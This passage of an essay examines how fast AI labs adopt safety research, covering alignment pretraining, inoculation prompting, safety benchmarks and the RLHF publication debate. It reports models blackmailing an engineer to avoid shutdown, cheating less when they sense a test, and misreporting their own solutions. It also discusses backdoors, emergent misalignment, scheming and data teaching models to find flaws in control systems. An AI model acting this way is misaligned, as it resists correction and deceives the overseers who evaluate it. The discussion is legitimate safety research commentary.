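The longest of the recent adoption histories concerns the text a model learns from. In February 2023, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences* (Korbak, Shi and colleagues) proposed using human preferences during pretraining instead of leaving them to post-training. Almost three years later, *Alignment Pretraining* (Tice, Radmard and colleagues, 2026) reported the first controlled study of how text about AI affects the models that learn from it. Extra text about well-behaved AI sharply reduced misaligned behaviour, and extra text about misaligned AI notably increased it. The paper recommended that developers pretrain models for alignment as well as for ability.

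By then Anthropic was already doing something similar. In tests using fictional dilemmas, its Claude 4 models had sometimes blackmailed an engineer to avoid being shut down. In *Teaching Claude Why*, Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues (2026) attribute this mainly to a gap in safety training. Nearly all of that training had used ordinary chat, but in the dilemmas the model had tools and could act. They think the model treated the dilemma as the opening of a dramatic story and behaved as AI characters often do in science fiction.

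Anthropic first tried the obvious remedy of training a model on about 10,000 examples that closely resembled the test and in which the model behaved well. This lowered the rate of misbehaviour only from 22% to 15%. Examples in which the model also reasoned about its values lowered it to about 3%, and a larger set of about 85 million tokens lowered it to about 1%. Anthropic then tried conversations in which a user faces an ethical dilemma and the model gives advice, and 3 million tokens of these worked as well as the 85 million.

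The researchers also trained models on documents about Claude's constitution (Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave and why) and on stories about AI systems that behave admirably. Although the stories were not about blackmail or the other situations in the tests, training on a large collection of documents and stories cut the blackmail rate from 65% to 19%. In a separate experiment, the benefits of the documents lasted through later reinforcement learning. Anthropic applied the methods in *Teaching Claude Why* to every Claude model it released from Opus 4.5, in November 2025, up to the report's publication in May 2026.

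About 33 months passed between the 2023 paper and Opus 4.5, but Anthropic had little reason to act for much of that time. Chat-based safety training had been good enough while people mainly used models for chat, and Claude 4 was the first model family that Anthropic checked for misalignment during training. Anthropic could see and measure the failure by the time it released Claude 4 in May 2025, and the delay from then was only about six months.

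Ignorance of the idea probably didn't cause the earlier delay. Samuel Bowman is an author of *Teaching Claude Why*, and the list of publications in Korbak (2024), *Aligning language models with human preferences*, also names him as an author of the 2023 paper.

Whether Anthropic has adopted alignment pretraining depends on how narrowly one defines it. Tice and colleagues put their text into pretraining, while Anthropic adds its documents afterwards. Anthropic was already relying on the main idea in early 2026, but it published its detailed account about six months after releasing the first model trained that way. An outsider in early 2026 could have said that no lab was known to use alignment pretraining, and might have wrongly concluded that labs saw no value in it.

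Labs can also filter dangerous material out of the text before pretraining, so that the model never learns from it. OpenAI's 2024 system card for GPT-4o lists information about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats among the material the company filters for. Labs already filter pretraining text for quality, so filtering it for safety extends an existing routine. In the study of American cities, extensions of existing routines were far more likely to survive than new routines.

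### Asking for bad behaviour in order to prevent it

Inoculation prompting went from publication to use much faster. It is used when training data teach both a useful skill and a bad habit. The trainer adds an instruction to the examples telling the model to show the bad habit, trains the model as usual, and then leaves the instruction out when people use the model.

Tan, Woodruff and colleagues (2025), in *Inoculation Prompting*, showed how this works with a harmless habit. They trained OpenAI's GPT-4.1 on answers to mathematics questions, all written in Spanish and in capital letters. When they put "You always speak in Spanish" before every training example, the trained model answered other questions in English, often still in capitals. They explain that the instruction makes the Spanish unsurprising, so the model can fit the examples without changing how it behaves in general.

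The researchers then studied a more serious problem, emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes malicious in other ways too. Adding the instruction "You are a malicious, evil assistant" greatly reduced this with three sets of training data, and the models still learned the narrow behaviour. The instruction's meaning mattered, since a similarly worded instruction that did not mention any fault gave no protection in the insecure-code experiment. Another instruction protected models against a backdoor, a hidden phrase that sets off bad behaviour, without naming the phrase or identifying the examples that contained it.

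A second group published the same technique that month, October 2025. In November, Anthropic reported that it was already using inoculation prompting to train Claude. The method was unusually easy for a lab to adopt because it needs only a line of text, with no extra data or change to the training objective. Tan and colleagues worked at universities, a British government institute and the non-profit Center on Long-Term Risk, but they could run their main experiments on a leading model through OpenAI's fine-tuning service. The method also benefits labs commercially, because they can keep data that teach a useful skill but would otherwise cause problems.

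The lab adopted the method quickly, but how well it works remains unclear. Tan and colleagues had themselves found that a prompt such as "You write insecure code" could still bring out broad misalignment in a treated model. In February 2026 Maxime Riché, one of the paper's authors, co-wrote a critique arguing that a different effect confounds some of the results, because a model may learn to tie its behaviour to the training prompt. Changing the prompt would then hide the behaviour instead of preventing it. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) argued in April that several common interventions can similarly hide emergent misalignment until something in the context triggers it. A lab's use of a safety method is evidence in its favour, but in this case the lab adopted the method before the main published criticisms appeared.

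### How well experts judge safety proposals

A lab has to decide which ideas are worth testing before it has any results. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) measured how well people and AI models do this for safety research. A Claude model wrote the proposals, and experienced safety researchers scored them from 1 to 5, first alone and then after discussing their disagreements in pairs. The benchmark uses only scores that the researchers were strongly confident in after discussion, and compares only proposals whose scores differed by at least two points, which left 92 pairs of proposals.

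The best model, Claude Fable 5, preferred the same proposal as the experts in 60% of the pairs, compared with an estimated 77% for another human researcher. According to Baig and colleagues, almost all the models scored close enough to 50% that they could have been guessing. These included Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents. With only 92 pairs, each score has a margin of error of roughly ten points, so the scores are a poor guide to which models judge proposals best.

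The human figures are more relevant to labs' past decisions, because people made nearly all of those decisions. The researchers agreed with one another only 53% of the time before discussion. After discussion, agreement was 68% for confident judgements, and 77% when Baig and colleagues also excluded close calls.

A simple model gives a rough idea of how accurate such judgements are. Suppose that one proposal in each pair really is better, and that each researcher picks it with probability r, independently of the others. Two researchers agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

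agreement = r² + (1 − r)²

An agreement rate of 53% implies an accuracy, r, of about 0.62, and a rate of 68% implies 0.80. If a lab's managers pick the better of two proposals 62% of the time, the one they turn down has a 38% chance of being the better one. The true accuracy could be lower, because researchers who share a mistaken belief agree more often without being right more often.

The test was hard in ways that a lab's decisions may not be. The proposals all came from one model, so many were probably close in quality. When the researchers presented *TASTE* on LessWrong, one reader calculated that people had spent only about ten minutes on each proposal. Another objected that the people had discussed their choices while the models had not, and one of the researchers agreed that it might be fairer to say that models do worse than pairs of researchers who have discussed their choices.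 The benchmark also measures agreement with expert opinion, not how the projects would have turned out.

Models do far better when an experiment gives a clear result. *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026) tested 20 models on eight open-ended AI research problems. Each model designed experiments and interpreted the results, while a separate agent wrote the code. Claude Opus 5.5 could match the best human attempts with 2.3 times less computing power for experiments (margin of error 1.15 to 4.37 times). It also cost about a thirtieth as much per run as the human experts.

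TasteVal gives the model a problem to work on, while TASTE has it judge which project is worth doing, so their scores measure different skills. Still, the difference between the scores is consistent with the work of Chen and colleagues, in which AI agents beat experienced researchers' ideas on alignment failures that had a measurable score. Labs may soon be able to work through most of the safety ideas that a benchmark can test. The rest will still depend on people, who agree about half the time before they discuss the ideas with one another.

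### When feedback is late or misleading

*Hillclimbing AISafetyResearchBench* (frmsaul, 2026) separates research tasks scored by a number anyone can check from problems that can't yet be scored, such as whether a safety technique will keep working on smarter models. Nobody can observe the answer until those models exist, so a lab that tries such a technique today and sees no benefit can't easily tell whether the idea is bad or just early.

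A score that is quick to get can also be misleading. Anthropic trained Claude Sonnet 4.5 on examples that resembled its blackmail test, and the model's blackmail rate fell almost to zero. But in situations far from those examples, Sonnet 4.5 misbehaved much more often than Opus 4.5, which had not trained on them. Someone who compared the methods only by blackmail rate could have kept the worse one.

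It is harder to tell whether a safety method works when the model can recognise a test. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) gave Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 a task that tempts a model to cheat. The model cheated in 34% of runs, but the rate fell to 7% when the prompt began with a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. For the previous version, Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%. The work took a few days, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds, a training method that only taught a model to spot tests would look very successful.

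peralice was nearly fooled in another way. Fable 5.2 appeared so honest on a wider set of tests that the few answers marked as cheating looked like mistakes by the grader. On closer inspection, the model had said that its solutions used slightly different numbers from the ones in its code.

Unclear feedback weakens the argument from non-use because it makes a lab more likely both to miss a good idea and to adopt a bad one. Non-use had its greatest force for the cheap, visible training trick, where it lowered the chance that the idea was good from 10% to 4.9%. If the trick is just as cheap and visible, but the lab's chance of recognising a good result drops from 0.9 to 0.3 and its chance of adopting a bad idea rises from 0.05 to 0.15, non-use lowers the 10% only to 9.5%.

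Labs can act quickly when the feedback is clear. SecureBio, which assesses the risk that people will misuse AI in biology, tested GPT-6.2 Astra before its release (*GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report*, 2026). On October 30 it sent OpenAI its preliminary findings. An early version, tested with the separate filters around the model switched off, had rarely refused requests in a test about evading screening. OpenAI then supplied a version that refused every request in that test, and it released the model on November 17. The full product, with its filters on, had refused throughout, so OpenAI was strengthening a second layer of protection that most customers would never notice.

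### Product improvements and pure costs

These cases allow a rough comparison between safety ideas that also help to sell a model and ideas that mainly cost money.

| Measure | First proposed or reported | First known use | Delay | Benefit to the product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inoculation prompting | October 2025 | November 2025 | Under two months | Keeps useful but flawed training data |
| Documents about good behaviour | February 2023 | November 2025 | 33 months, or 6 from the release of Claude 4 | More trustworthy agents |
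| Repairing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra | October 30, 2026 | By November 17, 2026 | Under three weeks | Little |

The refusals took the least time, though they should have taken the longest if commercial value decided how fast labs move. This was probably because OpenAI had a failing score, an outside tester and a launch date. Repairing a known fault is also easier than adopting a new method. Of the two new methods, the one that needed a line of text spread much faster than the one that needed a large body of new documents. Both help the product, as does RLHF, so none of these methods shows how long a lab takes to adopt something customers would not pay for, and three cases would be too few to settle that anyway.

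The table also includes no measure that is expensive, does nothing for customers and lacks a clear score. Labs may rarely adopt such measures or rarely write about them, and outsiders can't easily tell which.

Even when a safety method is cheap, outsiders may not be able to tell whether labs use it. Fonseca Rivera, Shah and colleagues (2026), in *Item Response Theory for AI Safety*, applied a statistical method for analysing test questions to the results of 192 language models on eight safety benchmarks. For several of the benchmarks, about ten questions, chosen one at a time to suit the model, were enough to estimate its score, which cut the cost of testing by 97–99%. They recommend that labs adopt the approach. A lab that did so would save money, but it could shorten its internal tests without anyone outside noticing. The paper came out in August 2026, so four months without an announcement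 would be only weak evidence that labs aren't using the method.

Security against misuse is closer to a pure expense for labs, since most customers never try to get help with an attack. In July 2026 the research organisation FAR.AI tested how well the safeguards of four leading models resisted people seeking help with chemical, biological or cyber attacks. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026) reports that Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol withstood the tests. An attacker could get past the safeguards of either of the others, Grok 4.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro, for less than $300.

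FAR.AI published a minimum standard alongside the results, consisting only of defences that developers already run in their products. If a lab lacks one of these defences, it's probably not because the defence doesn't work or because no lab could afford it, since at least one competitor already runs it. A test like this can't show whether the lab was saving money, sparing its customers inconvenience or short of staff.

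## What the argument does to decisions in AI alignment

Alignment researchers often have to decide which problems to work on, and whether to publish an idea that might also make AI more powerful. Both decisions depend partly on what they think labs already know. A researcher who thinks labs will find every good idea can publish freely, but has little reason to work on anything a lab might want.

### The dispute over RLHF

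In early 2023, soon after ChatGPT became famous, Paul Christiano defended his work on RLHF at OpenAI between 2017 and 2020. Some people in AI safety thought the work had done more harm than good because of its capabilities externality, the side effect of safety research making AI systems more powerful or bringing powerful systems sooner. RLHF makes models more useful, which helps them earn money that pays for more powerful models.

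Christiano thought this effect was small. RLHF was not yet important to labs' income, he wrote, because training a model to imitate good answers worked nearly as well. As RLHF became more valuable, it also became more certain that others would have developed it. He later made a "wild" guess that his work on RLHF and early language models had brought powerful AI forward by a few days. In return, the field gained a working basic method, which he thought researchers needed before they could study how human feedback fails or build something better.

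Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, replied that RLHF was almost the only difference between GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He estimated that ChatGPT had done as much for AI capabilities as $10 billion of extra investment, partly by setting off a race between Google and Microsoft. He also pointed out that no other lab focused on capabilities had built its own RLHF system between the releases of GPT-3 and ChatGPT. He left out Anthropic because many of its staff had come from OpenAI. He gave the gap between the releases as a year and a half, but it was more than two years, which slightly strengthens his point.

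Habryka also recalled that Christiano had earlier doubted that RLHF mattered commercially. Christiano reasoned that if a lack of RLHF were holding back sales, more people who cared about capabilities would have been working on it. Habryka warned that he might be misremembering the details. If he remembered correctly, Christiano had used a form of the argument from non-use, and the success of ChatGPT suggests that it led him to the wrong conclusion.

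Christiano answered that he had always expected labs to adopt RLHF eventually. His team had developed it before it had much commercial value, he said, and others would have developed it once it did. This position is consistent, because labs can reasonably ignore a method in 2019 and want it badly in 2022. But how much his work changed depends on how quickly other labs would have developed RLHF in 2022 without an example to copy. Nobody could observe that, because OpenAI already had the method.

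He suggested that John Schulman would have replaced him. He believed that Schulman's team had built ChatGPT, and that Schulman, a specialist in reinforcement learning, would have used RLHF or something equally good anyway. Habryka was not convinced, because Schulman also cared about safety and might have avoided RLHF if someone had argued forcefully that it would speed up commercial AI.

Christiano's history of the project partly supports Habryka. Before 2017, most of the machine-learning researchers he talked to thought training AI with expensive human judgements was impractical. A belief that common could have held back several labs at once. Christiano also conceded that much of the research meant to build on RLHF had not worked well on models like GPT-3, so safety researchers could have worked on something else while waiting for others to develop RLHF.

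Christiano and Habryka also disagreed about why ChatGPT had succeeded. Christiano gave more credit to its chat format, its easy access and improvements in the underlying model. Microsoft's Bing chatbot then seemed to offer a test, because Gwern had guessed that Microsoft trained it without RLHF. It behaved so badly that Habryka called it economically unviable. Another commenter blamed poor training, noting that the chatbot repeated itself in a way that other models trained without RLHF did not. The chatbot couldn't settle the disagreement, because it was a single case and outsiders had to guess how it was trained.

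Habryka and Christiano turned out to disagree less than it had first seemed. Habryka explained that he was comparing his $10 billion with total AI investment of $200–500 billion in 2023, and Christiano said he could probably accept an increase of 2–5%. Christiano estimated that ChatGPT's release had brought powerful AI forward by 1 to 4 weeks. Habryka estimated 8 to 16 weeks, partly because he expected the new money to go more directly into building general AI. He credited RLHF with at least half of ChatGPT's impact, which would make RLHF's share at least 4 to 8 weeks.

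### Competition and compounding

Conjecture objected to the assumption behind Christiano's defence, arguing that markets approach efficiency only under heavy competition, when people with the relevant information work to make them efficient. Few researchers worked at the cutting edge of machine learning, and before ChatGPT they faced little market pressure. Conjecture accepted that someone might eventually have developed RLHF, but warned researchers not to assume that what seems obvious to them is obvious to everyone.

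This objection resembles Grossman and Stiglitz's argument about the cost of information. It was stronger in 2023 than it is now. Labs compete much harder, and AI agents have made many ideas easy to test, so by Conjecture's own standard it is now safer to assume that others will find an idea.

Conjecture also argued that even a small advance can do great harm later because progress compounds. It drew an exponential curve on which a slight increase in capabilities today brings a lethal AI much sooner. One critic replied that the "small" increase in the drawing would otherwise take the field a third to a half of the time left before catastrophe.

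The critic then pointed to the equation for exponential growth:

dC/dt = k × C

Here C is the level of AI capabilities and k is its growth rate. If a discovery suddenly raises C by a fraction g, the world reaches every later level of capability sooner by

time saved = ln(1 + g) / k

A gain in capabilities saves exactly as much time as the rest of the field would have needed to make the same gain. If capabilities double every year, for example, a 10% gain saves about 50 days. That is true whether the dangerous level is two years away or ten, even though the absolute gap in capabilities grows over time.

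Conjecture said the drawing was only an illustration and gave a financial example. Suppose a discovery attracts an extra $2 billion of investment, which then grows by 20% a year. After ten years, it is worth about $12.4 billion. If the discovery comes five years later, the extra investment is worth only about $5 billion by the same date.

The critic asked why the discovery should be worth the same amount whenever it comes. If it adds 1% to investment instead of a fixed $2 billion, the total after ten years is the same whether it comes early or late. Under exponential growth, publishing such a discovery early therefore does not affect capabilities after the date when somebody else would have made it.

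That result changes if progress is faster than exponential, perhaps because AI speeds up AI research. If growth is proportional to C² instead of C, getting a 10% gain one year early brings every later capability level forward by about 33 days. A discovery can also have a lasting effect by drawing new companies into the race, which was one of Habryka's main worries about ChatGPT.

Conjecture also said that small accelerations would add up if every alignment researcher excused their own in this way. If a hundred researchers each brought powerful AI forward by three days, it would arrive 300 days sooner, or less if some of them would have found the same ideas as others.

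The critic also observed that replaceability is not a reason to advance capabilities, since it only reduces the harm of doing so. A researcher still needs some benefit to weigh against that harm, and replaceability reduces the benefit too. If somebody else would publish the idea within a year, the world would get its safety benefits within a year anyway.

In another online debate, a researcher drew the opposite conclusion about publishing. If people building advanced AI will necessarily discover an idea, this researcher prefers to keep thinking about it in private and discuss it openly only after somebody else publishes it. In the meantime, nobody else can correct the idea or build on it.

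### Ideas that lab researchers may not have had

Cameron D. (2026), in *Your speculations about capabilities are not automatically safe*, describes how safety researchers justify discussing capabilities in public by saying that labs already know the ideas. They argue that lab researchers have thought about the subject longer and more deeply, so the labs will learn nothing new from the discussion and it can't speed up AI.

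Cameron D. has also used this argument but now thinks it is wrong. Some questions are so complicated and connect to so many other fields that there are many promising ways to think about them. An expert can know far more about such a question than an outsider and still not have had the outsider's idea.

Suppose that labs have already thought of 95% of the ideas outsiders post, the figure used earlier for a cheap training trick. Among 20 independent ideas, there is a 64% chance that at least one is new to them. Most new ideas are bad, though. If 10% of them are good, only one posted idea in 200 would be both new and good, and a lab would still have to notice it. The risk from a single post is therefore small, but labs' quick adoption of Muon shows that it isn't zero.

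### Can a skill be both easy to improve and neglected?

One popular plan in AI safety is to make AI systems better at the skills alignment research needs, so that they can help with it in time. In *AI Tools for Existential Security*, Vaintrob and Cotton-Barratt (2025) argued that some useful applications of AI could be sped up meaningfully, including tools that help people reason and coordinate. Later proposals have focused on philosophy and on conceptual reasoning, which is reasoning about questions that no experiment or proof can practically settle.

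In a 2026 LessWrong post, the author questioned whether supporters of such plans are consistent. They justify the work by saying that it is tractable and that labs are ignoring it. When somebody worries that it will speed up AI in general, they say that labs have spent billions on capabilities and have already made all the easy gains. The author thought it hard to believe both if alignment and capabilities research require overlapping skills, as the author expected.

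The author cited the prompt "let's think step by step" as a warning. It seemed a harmless way to get more careful answers from a model, but it worked on many kinds of problem and encouraged labs to develop new training techniques. The author argued that the plan took unnecessary risks when other work looked equally promising, but did not claim to know that it would do more harm than good.

A researcher who makes such training and test data replied that both claims can be true, because labs work hard on general skills but neglect some narrow ones. The researcher compared philosophy to Ainu, a language with very few speakers. An Ainu speaker could make models much better at debating ethics in Ainu without making them much better at it in English. Similarly, models may have weaknesses in philosophy that are easy to fix, even though outsiders can add little to labs' work on mathematics or coding.

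The researcher had seen one such weakness while working on decision theory, the study of how to choose rationally. Some earlier Claude models occasionally justified a choice with statements like "because 0>1", but the researcher did not remember them making such mistakes in other subjects. Lab employees had also said that philosophy data would not help much because it was too far from what customers use models for. That would explain why a lab might not make an easy improvement.

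The reply shows that the two claims are compatible, but not that both are true. Whether both are true depends on how much better a model becomes at AI research after training on philosophy, which neither side had measured. The post's author said that examples of methods that produced narrow improvements but didn't work elsewhere would be a reason to change position.

*Introducing the Conceptual Reasoning Index* (Cooper, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2026) provides some relevant measurements. The index combines three tests. In one, which counts for 60% of the score, models rate arguments on subjects such as philosophy and AI risk, and the researchers compare these ratings with those of human experts. The other two test whether a model's beliefs are consistent and how well it reasons about decision theory.

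In August 2026 the best model, Claude Opus 5, scored 73.6, compared with an estimated ceiling of about 91. Some companies' best models on many other tests, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, scored lower on this one than another model from the same company. This suggests that conceptual reasoning is partly separate from general ability, as claimed in the reply.

But scores had also risen roughly in a straight line since late 2024, and Cooper and colleagues loosely estimated that models would start to reach the ceiling of the largest test in about another year. If so, outsiders who work on the skill may bring the improvement forward only by months. However, a model could do well on the index without doing good alignment research, and models did worse than people at judging safety proposals in the TASTE benchmark.

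Labs don't completely ignore the subject either. Anthropic collaborated on the index, and Northeastern University's *Why big AI labs are hiring so many philosophers*, which summarises an article in The Economist, reports that labs increasingly look for people trained in philosophy. Hiring philosophers makes complete neglect less likely, though it doesn't show that labs train models to do philosophy well.

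Even if labs neglect a skill, improving it may be a bad idea. williawa (2026) argues in *A Basic Case Against Differentially Accelerating Conceptual Reasoning* that current AI systems are safe largely because they are relatively weak at conceptual reasoning. Improving it could turn a slightly misaligned model into one that schemes, meaning it hides its real aims while working towards them. Supporters of improving conceptual reasoning had called this risk a much more important drawback than any effect on the pace of AI, but they expected the work to speed up safety more than scheming.

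The researcher who gave the Ainu example raised a related danger. Because neglect increases the effect of one person's work, whether good or bad, somebody could change a lot by improving a skill that would help an AI take power and that no lab is training. They might, for example, make a dataset that teaches models to find flaws in the systems meant to control them. Improving a skill that labs already train hard would probably change little.

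### Leaving problems to the labs

People can also leave a safety problem alone because they trust labs to solve it. Labs have the computing power and many of the best researchers, so it's natural to assume that they will solve any problem that is important enough. They are making progress on some safety problems. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026) says that as models become more capable, they are also becoming more aligned by several measures, including how well they follow their specifications. But it adds that the improvement is too small for the higher stakes that come with greater capabilities.

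People may also overestimate how many researchers are working on the problem. Nguyen and peterbarnett (2026) wrote *PSA* in response to somebody who assumed that a large share of the AI safety community was working directly on aligning superintelligent AI, meaning AI far more capable than people. They could name only the Alignment Research Center, parts of Google DeepMind, scattered individuals and probably a newly announced group called Sequent. Many other safety researchers test models for dangerous abilities, assess risks or work on policy. *Nobody’s on the ball on AGI alignment* had earlier made the same complaint, that outsiders imagine many people are working on alignment when few are.

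One reply to *PSA* put the number of people doing direct alignment research at a few hundred. It counted people who study how to supervise current models, how training generalises, and how models work internally, because many of the lessons will probably apply to more powerful systems. Nguyen and peterbarnett added a note calling their original title "unnecessarily provocative" and accepting that people could define direct alignment research differently.

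The number of groups already working on a problem affects how much somebody thinking of joining could contribute. Suppose, with made-up numbers, that each group has an independent 2% chance of solving the problem. If four groups are already working on it, a fifth raises the chance that at least one succeeds by about 1.8 percentage points. If there are already 50, one more adds about 0.7 points, which is still not negligible. The newcomer adds more than this if the existing groups share a mistaken approach and the newcomer has a different one.

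Labs may also start too late. In a discussion in December 2022, Christiano predicted that labs would spend 5–50% of their total investment on alignment, depending on how serious the risks looked, while Gabriel Alfour of Conjecture expected 1–5%. Even Christiano's figure might not be enough if the money arrives late. Another researcher has argued that some problems need a few people to spend years rebuilding the basic concepts, as happened with general relativity. If so, a lab can't make up for a late start by hiring a thousand people in the final year.

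A person who leaves a problem to the labs is relying on what the labs will do in future. Dropping a promising idea because labs haven't used it yet is also a mistake, since this assumes too much about what they have already tried. Alignment pretraining, for example, looked neglected until people outside the labs tested it. A member of Geodesic Research, which took part in those tests, said the shortage of people working directly on alignment had led them to start the organisation.

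Outsiders do have a disadvantage, as another commenter on the exchange pointed out. Many can't train large models, and they have less influence on labs than they once did. So they have a reason to choose ideas they can test on small models or through a lab's public services, as the inoculation prompting researchers did.

### When a test is worth running

An idea that is probably bad can still be worth testing, if the test is cheap and the idea would be valuable if it worked. Suppose that p is the chance that the idea is good, d is the chance that the test detects a good idea, V is the value of finding one, and c is the cost of the test. Ignoring the cost of false alarms for now, the test is worth running when

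p × d × V > c

The test breaks even when V is 1/(p × d) times its cost. The table uses the earlier made-up examples, with an assumed 80% chance that the test detects a good idea and a 2.5% chance that a bad idea passes by luck.

| Idea | Chance that it is good | Break-even value, as a multiple of the test's cost | Chance that it is good after passing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any of them, before considering non-use | 10% | 12.5 | 78% |
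| Costly safety measure | 9.8% | 13 | 78% |
| Mostly hidden training trick | 9.0% | 14 | 76% |
| Cheap, visible training trick | 4.9% | 25 | 62% |

Even when labs' non-use of an idea counts most strongly against it, this only doubles the value the idea needs to justify a test. For the other ideas, non-use hardly changes the decision.

The AI agents that Chen and colleagues used to search for alignment methods cost about $4 an hour each, so five of them working for two days would cost $960. For a test of the visible trick to break even at that price, a good result would have to be worth about $24,000, which is a modest amount for a lab. A $5 million training run, roughly what GPT-3 cost, would need a payoff of about $125 million.

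These figures leave out the cost of following up a success. Suppose every idea that passes the first test gets a second, conclusive test that costs ten times as much. About 6% of ideas like the visible trick would reach the second test, and the break-even value would rise from 25 to about 42 times the cost of the first test.

A poor test changes the answer even more. If a small experiment would detect a good idea only 30% of the time, perhaps because the benefit appears mainly in large models, the break-even value is 68 times the cost for the visible trick and 37 times for the hidden one. If the benefit appears only in large models, a small test can't detect it and isn't worth running.

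V should include only what the test changes. If a lab would discover the same thing a year later, V is the value of having it a year earlier. If a safety method also makes AI more powerful, V should be lower to account for the harm from added capabilities, and it could be negative. The calculation can justify privately testing an idea that the researcher would then decide not to publish.

### Questions to ask first

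Before rejecting an idea because no lab visibly uses it, a researcher can ask one question about each of the five steps from a good idea to visible use.

| Step | Question | Non-use is weak evidence if |
|---|---|---|
| Thinking of the idea | Would somebody at a lab have come across it? | It combines fields that few people know, or solves a problem researchers find dull |
| Testing it | Could a lab have tested it cheaply, and for how long? | It needs a full-scale run, or models that labs have only just built |
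| Recognising the result | Would the benefit show up in something labs already measure? | The benefit is rare, delayed or easy to mistake for noise |
| Adopting it | Who gains from it, and who has to do the extra work? | Most of the benefit goes to people who don't pay the lab, or it needs a new stage of training |
| Seeing it in use | How would an outsider find out? | A lab could use it without changing anything that outsiders can inspect |

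For BitNet, the method with three-valued weights, the first question is easy to answer because Microsoft published the idea. The main doubt is whether labs have tested it, because a full-scale run costs so much. Labs would probably recognise a good result, since they already measure model quality and running costs and would gain directly from cheaper models. Outsiders could see the method in use only in models with downloadable weights. It would therefore be most useful to find out whether anybody has trained a large model this way, and how it compared with an ordinary model that cost as much to train.

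The same questions help a researcher decide whether to publish an idea that could make AI more powerful. If labs are unlikely to have thought of the idea or tested it, the fact that they don't use it is weak evidence that it is bad. They are also less likely to find it soon on their own, so publishing it could speed them up more. If the main uncertainty is whether outsiders would know that a lab was using the idea, a lab may already be using it. That lab would learn nothing new from publication, but its rivals could still benefit.
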